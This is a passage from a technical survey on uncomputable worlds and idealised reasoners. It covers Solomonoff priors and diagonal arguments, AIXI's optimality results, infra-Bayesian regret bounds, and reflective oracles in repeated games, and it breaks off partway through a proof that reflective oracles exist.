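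Another way to enlarge the prior is to give the universal machine a halting oracle. The prior then covers every world that a machine with this oracle could produce, including those that display Omega or the halting sequence. Putnam's proof carries over word for word, since if a machine with the oracle can calculate p, a machine with the same oracle can print D. Sterkenburg notes that his own proof carries over too, and that the two together rule out a universal predictor at every level of the hierarchy of halting oracles. The contradiction arises only when a type of machine computes its own diagonal function, as *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* stresses, and a stronger machine can compute it without trouble. Each gap therefore closes one level up, where another opens. (Reflective oracles avoid the contradiction by randomising.)

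In a discussion under his post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a prior based on descriptions in a formal theory, such as set theory, instead of programs. Each description of an object X would add $n^{-l}$ to the probability of X, where n is the number of symbols in the alphabet and l is the length of the description. The prior would cover any world that set theory can define, even if no machine could produce it.

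One commenter asked about the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, and it can't be proved or disproved from the usual axioms. Dai answered that the description counts towards 0 if the hypothesis is true and towards 1 if it is false. He thought that not knowing which is the case was the same kind of problem as being unable to calculate Solomonoff's prior, and that a theory of uncertainty about mathematics might solve both.

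However, set theory cannot define this prior. Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent formal language able to express arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. A richer language can define truth for those sentences, but defining truth for the richer language's own sentences takes a still richer one, and so on without end.

This problem also arises for priors about arithmetic, which is far weaker than set theory. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies priors that assign probabilities to sentences. If a prior gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood, a formula of arithmetic that defined the prior would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. It follows that no oracle at a finite level of the hierarchy of halting oracles is enough to compute such a prior.

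Mercier and colleagues then require certainty only about sentences provable from the standard axioms of arithmetic. Limit-computable priors of this kind exist. One can build such a prior by going through all sentences in order, accepting each one unless it contradicts the axioms and the sentences already accepted, and then mixing several such collections. But no prior of this kind is lower semicomputable, and Mercier and colleagues consider the limit-computable ones useless in practice because nothing bounds an estimate's error at any finite stage.

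### The Berry-paradox argument

The Berry paradox concerns "the smallest number that cannot be defined in under twelve words", a phrase that seems to define that number in eleven. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, used it to argue against every candidate for a universal prior. For any prior P, we can describe an object as the first one whose probability under P is below some very small number. P gives this object a tiny probability even though its description is short, which a prior that favours short descriptions should not do.

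Abram Demski replied that description length need not be the only thing that determines a prior, and asked whether the argument could rest on dominance alone. Dai showed that it could. With smaller numbers than he used, the construction goes as follows. For each n = 1, 2, 3, …, let $x_n$ be the first object, in some fixed order, with $P(x_n)<9^{-n}$. Define

$$P'(x)=\tfrac12P(x)+\sum_{n\,:\,x_n=x}3^{-n}.$$

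The powers of 1/3 add up to 1/2, so P′ is a proper probability distribution. It gives $x_n$ at least $3^{-n}$, which is more than $3^n$ times what P gives it. Since $3^n$ grows without bound, no constant factor is large enough for P to dominate P′. The definition of P′ uses only P and some arithmetic, so if P is definable at some level of Tarski's hierarchy, P′ is definable at most one level higher.

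Demski also suspected that the paradoxical object was ill-defined, because a universal prior would have to refer to all of Tarski's levels at once and so could not belong to any of them. Dai answered that the object is well-defined for any particular well-defined P. Perhaps no one can state "no universal prior exists" as a single theorem about all levels, but there will be a counterexample to any specific prior that someone proposes. Demski agreed and said he expected any solution to the older paradoxes of truth to carry over to this one. He thought that a good theory might remain vulnerable to Dai's argument and explain why that is acceptable.

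### Retreating from the world to our methods

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, offered such an explanation in the same thread. In his view, Solomonoff's prior is an attempt to beat every computable probability distribution over the universe, and it does not assume that the universe is computable. When people reason about uncomputable physics, their reasoning is, on his account, a computation, so the mixture contains it. Dai granted that a computable human could not beat the prior at prediction. Demski objected that other uncomputable priors dominate Solomonoff's and therefore also keep up with every computable forecaster, so Yudkowsky's explanation gives no special reason to choose Solomonoff's.

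Sterkenburg has a more basic objection to the retreat from "the world is computable" to "our methods are computable". He compares it to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which says that induction may fail, but will succeed if any method does. A mixture over all computable predictors seems to meet this standard, since its regret is bounded on every sequence. But it was compared only with computable predictors because people can use no others, and the mixture is itself uncomputable, so by the same reasoning it does not count as a method.

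Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method, even with Levin's semimeasures. M belongs to the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures, but its predictions are only limit-computable, and he sees no natural reason to identify the possible prediction methods with this class. If they were instead all the limit-computable predictors, the diagonal argument would again rule out a universal one. Even if the predictor need not be usable, M's ability to learn every computable law is no reason to prefer it, because the simpler mixture over computable measures can do the same and its probabilities, unlike M's, always sum to one. This conclusion fits his earlier view, in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), that the characteristic assumption of Solomonoff prediction is effectiveness (computability) rather than simplicity.

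The regret guarantee is still a valid theorem about M. The objection is to using it as a reason to adopt M, because it compares M only with alternatives that someone could run, and M itself cannot be run.

### Approximations that never come to agree

Ray Solomonoff called his prior a "gold standard" that practical systems could approximate. Different universal machines give different priors, and the usual defence is that their predictions converge as data accumulate. Neth argues that the appeal to approximation undermines this defence, because the proof of convergence requires the priors to give probability zero to the same events. Every computable approximation gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence D, but another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability.

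For example, a fair-coin prior always forecasts 1/2, so the recipe for D prints 0000…. A second prior puts half its weight on the fair coin and half on endless zeros. After ten zeros, it gives another zero a probability above 0.999, while the fair-coin prior still gives 1/2. As the zeros continue, the probability that they never end rises from 1/2 towards 1 under the second prior and stays at 0 under the fair-coin prior.

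Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor, even a fair coin, counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior under some choice of universal machine and limit on its resources. One could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but Neth objects that this would build in assumptions about the world beyond computability, which the prior was meant to avoid.

A referee suggested to Neth that an agent's real probabilities could be Solomonoff's, with the approximations only as tools for calculating them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, because it can represent and act on only a computable one. His doubt assumes that physical agents are computable. Someone who defended the referee's suggestion by denying this would also have to consider uncomputable rivals, which the regret guarantee does not cover.

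A better defence is that M's loss is limited even on its own diagonal sequence D, which is uncomputable. M dominates the fair coin, so its total loss on the first n digits of D is at most n bits plus a constant, and no computable rival does better by more than a constant. Dai pointed out that if forecasters had to name the next digit, always guessing 0 would be right infinitely more often on D than following M. Yudkowsky replied that M's forecasts would approach 1/2, so M would be wrong by ever smaller margins, and that only an adversary more powerful than the forecaster would produce such a sequence.

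The defender can then apply the same argument to a smaller mixture, made of all programs up to a certain length, each with a fixed time per forecast. The regret guarantee still holds by the same proof, and this mixture is computable. Its diagonal sequence is computable too, but computing it requires running the entire mixture, which takes more time than any program on the list is allowed. So for any limit on the rivals' resources, there is a predictor that someone could in principle run and that never falls far behind any of them, even in an uncomputable world. This answers Sterkenburg's main objection, because the predictor is now a method, although it needs more resources than its rivals. The extra computation is enormous, since a limit of 100 bits already allows for up to about $10^{30}$ programs. Neth's objection still applies, because two such mixtures with different lists can disagree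 forever.

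## Proofs about action: AIXI and agents that do not assume the true world is among their hypotheses

A forecaster's predictions do not affect the sequence it observes, but an agent's choices affect both what happens next and what the agent observes. Guarantees about prediction therefore do not automatically imply guarantees about reward. In an uncomputable world, the regret guarantee still holds for a forecaster, but AIXI, the agent that Hutter built on the Solomonoff prior, has no comparable guarantee.

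### The AIXI formula

AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action $a_k$ and then receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. The last cycle is m. Demski and Garrabrant write AIXI's rule for choosing its action as

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\big[r_k+\dots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over all programs q that output exactly these observations and rewards when the universal machine U runs them on the actions $a_1\dots a_m$. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so this is the Solomonoff prior with the agent's actions as an extra input. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. AIXI looks ahead through the alternating sums and maxima. Each sum averages over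 what the environment might send, and each maximum represents AIXI then choosing the best action available. The arg max picks the action with the highest average.

Suppose one cycle remains and only two programs fit the history. A 3-bit program gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and a 5-bit program gives 0 for left and 10 for right. Left scores $1\cdot2^{-3}=0.125$ and right scores $10\cdot2^{-5}\approx0.31$. AIXI goes right, although it considers the 3-bit program four times as probable.

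In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) worked out how uncomputable AIXI is. An agent can be limit-computable if it only has to come within a fixed margin of the highest expected reward, which means an ordinary program can converge on its choices by revising its guesses. Leike found that AIXI's exact choices are not limit-computable, because a program comparing two actions has only estimates of their values, and if the values are equal, the estimates may keep changing order forever. A machine with a halting oracle can converge on the exact choices in this way. If the agent knew which computable environment it was in, an ordinary program could find a choice within any margin of the best, so most of the difficulty comes from averaging over all programs.

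### Perfect predictions and lost reward

An agent faces a machine with two levers. Lever A gives a reward of 0.5 every time, and the agent knows this. It has two hypotheses about lever B. With probability 0.4, B gives a reward of 1 every time. With probability 0.6, the first pull of B breaks the machine, and neither lever ever gives a reward again.

If m rounds remain, pulling A throughout earns 0.5m. Pulling B throughout earns m with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.4m. Waiting before trying B doesn't help, since B's average is lower however many rounds remain. The agent therefore pulls A forever.

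Now suppose B would have paid 1 every time. In each round the agent chooses A, predicts a payment of 0.5 with certainty and receives it, so its log loss is zero. Both hypotheses about B predict the same payment from A, so the odds between them never change. After 1,000 rounds the agent has made no wrong prediction and has missed out on 500 units of reward. The true world is computable and had a prior probability of 0.4, so this happens even when realizability holds.

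A regret guarantee is possible for prediction because a forecaster can score every rival on each digit that appears, but an agent that pulls A never finds out what a rival would have earned by pulling B. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) review attempts to prove such guarantees, which learning theorists call agnostic, for action. They report that regret can grow as the square root of the number of rival strategies, and that no guarantee is possible for some infinite classes of strategies. With the roughly $10^{30}$ programs of up to 100 bits as rivals, the square root would be $10^{15}$, whereas a forecaster that mixes the same programs falls at most about 100 bits behind any of them.

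Hutter gave two examples in which no agent can have a useful guarantee. In one, the agent's first action determines whether it receives a reward of 1 or 0 in every later cycle, and nothing indicates which action leads to which reward. Any agent therefore receives 0 in every later cycle in one of the two possible worlds.

In the other example, no mistake is permanent, but only one of N actions ever earns a reward. Specifying that action takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, or 20 bits if N is about a million. A forecaster would know the answer after one round, because it sees the right answer after each prediction. The agent learns only that its last action was wrong, so whatever order it tries the actions in, there is a world where it fails about a million times before finding the right one. An agent's errors can therefore be exponential in the number of bits needed to describe the world, whereas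 a forecaster's loss is at most about that number.

### Optimality results and their premises

AIXI has one optimality property by definition. If the environment is drawn at random from the Solomonoff prior, no agent has a higher expected reward. This premise is stronger than realizability because the prior must give the true odds, not just assign the true environment some positive probability. Demski and Garrabrant call the result fairly trivial.

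It is also little comfort when the prior is bad, as Leike showed. For any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), however bad, every environment can be given a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. A new prior then puts 99.9% of its weight on the twins and 0.1% on the original prior. While the agent follows the policy, no observation can distinguish an environment from its twin, so the twins keep 99.9% of the weight. An agent with this prior follows the policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

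For example, the agent might have to predict the next bit of a sequence, earning a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If the policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI with this prior scores 1/3, while random guessing scores 1/2. Yet this is a Solomonoff prior for some universal machine. Used as a predictor, it falls behind the original prior by at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, on any sequence. Changing the universal machine therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits to a forecaster's loss, but it can deprive an agent of nearly all its reward.

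Hutter proved that AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike showed that every policy has this property if the class contains all computable environments:

1. Suppose policy B does at least as well as policy A everywhere and better somewhere. Then there is some history after which A is more likely than B to take a certain action.
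2. Construct an environment that plays out this history and then pays 1 forever if the agent takes that action, and 0 forever if it does not.
3. A earns more than B in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

The environment in step 2 is computable even if A is not, because it needs to store only one finite history and one action. The proof still works if uncomputable environments are added to the class. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't require a computable world, but even an agent that never does anything is Pareto optimal.

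We could instead require an agent to learn well enough that its expected future reward approaches that of the best policy for the true environment, which Leike calls asymptotic optimality. He credits Laurent Orseau with the result that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, even when the true environment is computable. AIXI's estimates of its own policy's value do converge to the true value while it follows that policy. But at some point it judges its current strategy good enough and stops exploring. Some computable environment behaves as AIXI expects until then and later makes a higher reward available. Because AIXI never explores that option, its expected reward stays 1/2 below the best achievable forever, on a scale from 0 to 1.

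An agent that uses Thompson sampling does succeed. It draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike proved that its expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment in its class. In the lever example, each draw has a 0.4 chance of selecting the hypothesis that B gives a reward of 1, so the agent tries B after 2.5 draws on average. If the other hypothesis is true, trying B breaks the machine. The theorem still holds, because no action earns any reward after that and every policy is equally good. Leike concludes that in a world with traps, an agent either gets caught in one or is not asymptotically optimal. If the agent can always recover from mistakes and discounts future rewards in a suitable way, its average regret per round also tends to zero.

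The proof for Thompson sampling needs realizability, because it relies on the true environment keeping a positive probability. Without realizability, the agent can settle on the worse action. Suppose two levers give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0.9. The agent considers only two hypotheses, that these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, or that they are 0.3 and 0.35. Both are wrong, but on average a pull of either lever favours the first hypothesis, so its probability tends to 1. Under that hypothesis the first lever is better, so the agent settles on it and wins half the time, when the second lever would have won nine times in ten.

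The theorem holds for any countable class of environments, so it does not require the world to be computable. The environments that a machine with a halting oracle can produce also form a countable class. An agent that samples from them would be asymptotically optimal in those worlds too, though it would be harder to compute.

### The agent's place in the world

Demski and Garrabrant's remark that AIXI does not assume a computable world applies only to its predictions. They say nobody knows whether AIXI also acts well when the true world is not among its hypotheses, because the existing optimality results for its actions assume that it is.

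They also argue that uncomputable physics is a lesser problem than AIXI's definition of rationality, which relies on an agent much larger than the world it learns about. They compare this agent to someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game and can hold every possible game in mind. A robot is part of the world it is trying to understand. To store an exact model of that world, it would need to store an exact model of itself along with everything else, and it doesn't have room. So even if physics is computable, which would put the true world among AIXI's hypotheses, the exact hypotheses of any agent we could build would leave it out.

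Hutter's formula avoids the problem by treating actions as inputs from outside, which AIXI never has to predict. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied what happens without this separation. Their "joint AIXI" applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole history of actions and observations as a single sequence. The agent is uncomputable, and its choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so the whole history may follow none of its hypotheses even if everything apart from the agent is a short program.

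Since little is known about such a sequence of actions, Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case. In their simple test environment, the action is 0 or 1, and the reward equals the action. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's prior gives to the correct rewards tends to zero, whereas the ordinary AIXI prior always gives them at least some fixed positive probability. The proof reuses the sequence of copied digits that Lattimore and colleagues constructed.

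Normalising the prior helps here too, because joint AIXI then learns to predict any deterministic environment in its class, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether this extends to environments with randomness, or whether the unnormalised agent would ever choose the bad sequence of actions. To do so, it would have to keep choosing 0 some of the time, because otherwise the history would be a string of 1s, which the prior learns easily.

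Joint AIXI also treats its own action as evidence about the world. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses. On one it is raining and the agent takes an umbrella with probability 0.9, and on the other it is dry and the agent takes one with probability 0.1. When joint AIXI evaluates taking the umbrella, the probability of rain goes from 0.5 to 0.9, although umbrellas don't cause rain. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses assign no probabilities to actions, so they cannot lead it into this inference. (Versions of AIXI with a reflective oracle can predict their own actions without leaving their hypothesis class.)

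### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism is the main attempt to prove guarantees for agents that have no exact hypothesis about their world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who also writes as Diffractor, introduced it in 2020. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a solution to the problem of nonrealizability. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) explains that the physical world is far more computationally complex than any agent in it, so a hypothesis class that contained an exact description of the world would be intractably large.

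A Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis M instead gives, for each action a, a set M(a) of probability laws, and it is true if the actual law always belongs to the set. The sets are convex, so they also contain every weighted average of their members. The agent values an action by its expected reward under the worst law in the set,

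$$f^M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}\big[r(a,o)\big],$$

where r(a, o) is the reward for action a when the observation is o. If the agent knew that M was true, it would choose the action with the largest $f^M(a)$. This is the maximin rule.

In an example sequence, every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no known law. In each round the agent faces an odd-numbered bit and then an even-numbered bit, and for each it can bet on 0, bet on 1 or pass. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong bet pays nothing, and passing pays 0.6.

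The hypothesis "even bits are 0" is the set of all laws under which the even bit is certain to be 0. Betting that the even bit is 0 therefore pays 1 under every law in the set. On the odd bit, either bet pays nothing under the worst law for that bet. Choosing the bet by tossing a fair coin pays 0.5 on average whatever the bit is, and passing pays 0.6. The maximin choice is therefore to pass on the odd bit and bet that the even bit is 0, which guarantees 1.6 per round.

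This hypothesis is true even if the odd bits are the digits of Chaitin's Omega, or if an opponent chooses them after studying the agent's past bets. Either way, the world may follow no computable measure. A Bayesian would need a full probability law for the odd bits, and a wrong one could reduce its earnings. If the odd bits were fair coin tosses, a Bayesian that kept switching between biases of 1/3 and 2/3 would usually expect its bets to win two times in three. It would therefore bet and earn 0.5 per odd bit, when it could have earned 0.6 by passing.

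A learner has several hypotheses and does not know which are true. Suppose it considers three:

| Hypothesis | Maximin choice | Guaranteed reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| All bits are 0 | Bet 0 on both | 2 |
| Even bits are 0 | Pass, then bet 0 | 1.6 |
| Anything can happen | Pass on both | 1.2 |

More than one hypothesis can be true at once, since the wider ones allow everything that the narrower ones allow. A learner acts on the most optimistic hypothesis that the observations have not refuted. If the odd bits stay 0, it earns 2 per round. If an odd bit is 1, it earns only 1 in that round and then switches to passing on odd bits. Its total never falls more than 0.6 behind that of an agent that earns 1.6 per round, provided the even bits are always 0. The learner is a trivial program, and its guarantee holds even if no program could produce the sequence.

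### Regret bounds with noise

A single observation usually cannot refute a hypothesis about probabilities, so in realistic cases regret keeps growing, and the aim is to make it grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Appel and Kosoy define the regret of a learner π over T rounds, if M is true, as

$$\mathrm{REG}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta\,\models\,M}\Big(T\cdot\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a_t,o_t)\Big]\Big).$$

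Here θ maps each history and action to the environment's response, and $\theta\models M$ means that the response to an action a always follows a law in the set M(a). The first term in the brackets is the reward that someone who knew M could guarantee by using the maximin rule, and the second is what the learner earns on average. The maximum is over all environments that satisfy M, including uncomputable ones.

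Regret here compares the learner's reward with a guaranteed minimum rather than with the reward from the best actions in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy justify this easier standard by citing a family of worlds in which any learner's regret against the best actions in hindsight is exponential in the length of a task. A learner with low regret on every true hypothesis also benefits when the world is more favorable than the worst case. Its average reward comes close to or exceeds the largest minimum that any true hypothesis guarantees, as in the example with the bits.

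Most of the bounds are for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options (called arms) and past choices do not limit later ones. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves that for a large class of bandits with sets of laws, regret over N rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt N$. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 units over a million rounds, or a thousandth of a unit per round. The bound holds on average, and only if the learner knows the number of rounds in advance.

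Appel and Kosoy generalised this to a theory of which hypothesis classes an agent can learn. It uses a number that measures how well a learner can balance earning reward against gathering information about the hypotheses not yet ruled out. The size of this number determines whether regret can grow as T raised to a power less than 1. Their learner estimates which laws are possible by imitating a prediction market.

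They also treat tasks of several steps, in which actions do affect later steps until the task ends and the next one starts afresh. For tasks of H steps with S states, A actions and T repetitions, regret grows at most roughly as $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. The earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring the other factors, that is ten times $\sqrt T$ at a million repetitions. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could have regret of order $\sqrt T$.

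Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for a special case of the bandit problem. Each arm is a point x in a ball, each outcome is a point y in another ball, and the reward is a linear function of both. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the arm and the average outcome must satisfy together. Nature can choose any distribution of outcomes whose average satisfies them. (A further condition keeps the solutions of the equations from only just touching the ball of outcomes.)

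A simplified version of the learner works in blocks of n rounds:

1. It plays the same arm throughout a block and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about $1/\sqrt n$.
2. It keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it currently considers possible. If a new average falls outside, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.
3. For the next block it picks the arm whose worst outcome within the ellipsoid is best. If the ellipsoid allows no outcome at all for some arm, it tries that arm first.

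The ellipsoid starts small, so the learner starts out optimistic and becomes more cautious only when nature does something new. It may never discover everything that nature is allowed to do, but options that nature never uses cannot reduce the reward. With blocks of about $T^{2/3}$ rounds, regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. The full version improves this to roughly $\sqrt T$, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors, and runs in time polynomial in $T$ and the size of the problem's description.

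The coefficients in the equations can be any real numbers, so nearly all the hypotheses in this class are uncomputable, just as nearly all coin biases are. The learner still works because it only needs to estimate the equations as accurately as its data allow. So for this class of problems, an ordinary program has a guarantee about its reward that holds even if the world is uncomputable and the program has no exact hypothesis about it.

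### What the weaker assumption costs

These theorems still assume realizability. The actual law must always lie in the set given by some hypothesis in the class, and the bounds are not useful if it doesn't. One can always add the hypothesis that anything can happen, which is certainly true, but its guarantee may be very weak. In the betting example, the guarantee is 1.2 per round, which the agent gets by never betting.

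The choice of sets therefore matters as much as a Bayesian's choice of prior. Appel and Kosoy suggest applying the theory to a self-driving car, using precise laws for the motion of vehicles and wide sets for the habits of individual drivers. If the sets allow any driver to swerve into the car at any moment, the maximin choice may be to stay parked. But the guarantee can fail when a real driver does something the sets rule out.

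Pessimism can also reduce the agent's reward when the sets are right. Suppose the odd bits are 1 nine times out of ten, and no hypothesis in the class includes this frequency. The agent keeps passing for 0.6 when it could bet on 1 and earn 0.9 on average. A Bayesian forecaster using Laplace's rule would learn the pattern within a few dozen rounds. An infra-Bayesian can too, but only if someone has included hypotheses about frequencies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a 2026 paper, reports in its title an advantage in the worst case, which is what the maximin rule is designed to optimize. Such agents could still do worse than classical ones in ordinary conditions.

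The bounds also do not solve the problem of traps, since no mistake is permanent in a bandit problem or a task that starts afresh. If one of two actions ends all reward and the learner does not know which, an infra-Bayesian learner is as helpless as AIXI. Efficient learning may also be rare. Kosoy and Pathak proved that several small generalisations of their special case are NP-hard, so an efficient learner for any of them would yield efficient algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known efficient algorithm.

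### Where computation comes back in

The agents in these bandit problems are still separate from the world and receive outcomes through a fixed channel. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, proposed in 2021, drops this separation too. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan (2022) interviewed her about how it helps with naturalised induction, the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner.

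In this theory, a hypothesis describes both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. The universe counts as running a program if its physical state would be different had the program's output been different. For example, the display of a pocket calculator computing 7 × 8 depends on the answer, but the shape of a nearby rock does not. An agent can look for itself in the universe the same way, by asking what depends on the output of its own program.

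Each hypothesis is a set of laws, so it can leave much of physics unspecified, and the true law need not be computable. But the theory identifies agents by the programs they run, and a mind that depended on an uncomputable physical process would have no such program. The theory could not identify AIXI either, because AIXI is uncomputable.

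## Proofs about other agents: when a world of reasoners is not computable to the reasoner

AIXI considers only environments that a program could produce, but its own choices are not computable. When two such agents meet, each is part of the other's environment, so neither has the true environment among its hypotheses. This happens no matter how simple the physics and the rules of the game are. As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the guarantee that the agents' predictions will converge no longer applies, and they may never learn to predict each other.

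### Two Bayesians play matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins the round if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose they play forever and see each other's moves after each round. Each has a prior that gives positive probability to every computable sequence of moves by the other, and in each round makes the move it considers more likely to win. If both moves seem equally likely to win, it plays heads.

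No program can produce either player's moves:

1. Suppose a program does produce player 1's moves. Player 2's prior gives that sequence positive probability, so player 2 learns it and from some round on wins every time.
2. From that round on, player 2's moves are the opposite of player 1's. A program can produce player 2's whole sequence by storing the earlier moves and then reversing player 1's.
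3. Player 1's prior therefore gives player 2's sequence positive probability, so player 1 also wins every time from some round on.
4. Both players cannot win the same round, so the program in step 1 does not exist. Swapping the roles gives the same result for player 2.

The game itself can be written in a few lines of code, but each player observes a single fixed sequence that no program can print, so each player's world is uncomputable. The regret guarantee still holds for both players' forecasts, but each player was wrongly certain in advance that the other's moves would follow some computable law.

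The players cannot predict each other exactly even if they are ordinary programs that can read each other's source code. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider two such programs with unlimited time. If each simulates the other, it also has to simulate the other's simulation of itself, and neither ever finishes. No other method of exact prediction can work either, because if player 1 were certain to play heads, player 2 would predict this and play tails, and player 1 would predict that and play tails too. A player with a halting oracle could predict any ordinary program, but not an opponent with the same oracle.

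Game theory's usual answer is a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The only equilibrium in matching pennies is for both players to toss fair coins. But the definition doesn't explain why a reasoner who learns from experience would come to play the equilibrium. For example, a Bayesian who thinks the opponent will play heads with probability 0.51 has no reason to toss a coin.

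### The grain-of-truth problem

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players can learn to play an equilibrium. Their theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which every player knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's moves. Each player must play a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs must contain a grain of truth, meaning they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Play then comes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

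It is hard to find beliefs that meet this condition for all the players at once. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example that works. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects in every round. Defecting always gives a higher payoff in that round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The example uses the class of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects one of these strategies does best to cooperate until the opponent seems about to defect, and to defect from then on. This response is itself one of the strategies, so the class contains the best responses to its own members.

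If we add "tit for tat", which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response falls outside the class. We could add this response too, but Meulemans and colleagues explain that such repairs may never end, because a larger class changes the players' beliefs and therefore their best responses, which may again be missing. We also cannot use the class of all strategies, because it is uncountable and no prior can give each strategy positive probability. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class that contains the best responses of players who give positive probability to every strategy in it.

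### Why the problem looked unsolvable

Several theorems suggested that no interesting class could work. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise results by the economist John Nachbar from 1997 and 2005. In repeated games like matching pennies, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

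- Learnability: the players learn to predict each other.
- Caution and symmetry: if a strategy is in the class, so are simple modifications of it, such as the one that swaps heads and tails.
- Purity: for every strategy that randomises, the class has a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency: every player has a nearly best response in the class.

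Matching pennies shows the conflict. Suppose player 1 has a nearly best response in the class. By purity, there is a deterministic strategy D that makes only moves this response makes fairly often. By symmetry, player 2 can use the strategy that always beats D. If player 1's moves follow D, player 1 learns to predict player 2, so a nearly best response would almost never make a losing move. But all of D's moves lose, and the response still makes them fairly often.

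Dean Foster and Peyton Young described a different obstacle in a 2001 paper. They changed the payoffs of matching pennies by small random amounts drawn from a continuous range. A rational player randomizes only if both moves have exactly the same expected payoff, and with probability 1 the random changes rule this out. Both players then play deterministically, so either they fail to predict each other or one of them passes up a certain win.

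### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles to let a reasoner treat other reasoners as an ordinary part of its environment. A query to an oracle O is the question of whether a machine T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than a fraction p. T may toss coins and may itself consult O.

In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, restricted to machines that output 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if for every T and x there is a number q with

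$$P[T^O(x)=1]\ \le\ q\ \le\ 1-P[T^O(x)=0],$$

such that O always answers "yes" when p < q and always answers "no" when p > q. When p = q, it may answer at random, with any fixed probability of "yes".

If T always produces an output, both ends of the range are equal, and q is the true probability that T outputs 1. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, q can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle in effect divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. A machine can find q to within $2^{-k}$ with k queries at different values of p, but it can never establish that q exactly equals a given fraction.

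The hardest case seems to be a machine L that queries the oracle about whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". A standard technique lets L refer to its own code. If the oracle answers "yes" with probability r, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

- If 1 − r is greater than 1/2, the oracle must always answer "yes". Then r = 1 and 1 − r = 0, a contradiction.
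- If 1 − r is less than 1/2, the oracle must always answer "no". Then r = 0 and 1 − r = 1, again a contradiction.
- If 1 − r is exactly 1/2, the oracle may randomise, and r = 1/2 is consistent.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers L's question by tossing a fair coin. If L asked about 0.7 instead of 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "yes" with probability 0.3.

### Why such an oracle exists

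The machine L has a consistent answer, but infinitely many machines can ask about one another, and the oracle has to satisfy them all at once. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that it can, using a fixed-point theorem:

1. Write down a guess, which gives each query a probability of "yes" and each machine a probability of outputting 1.
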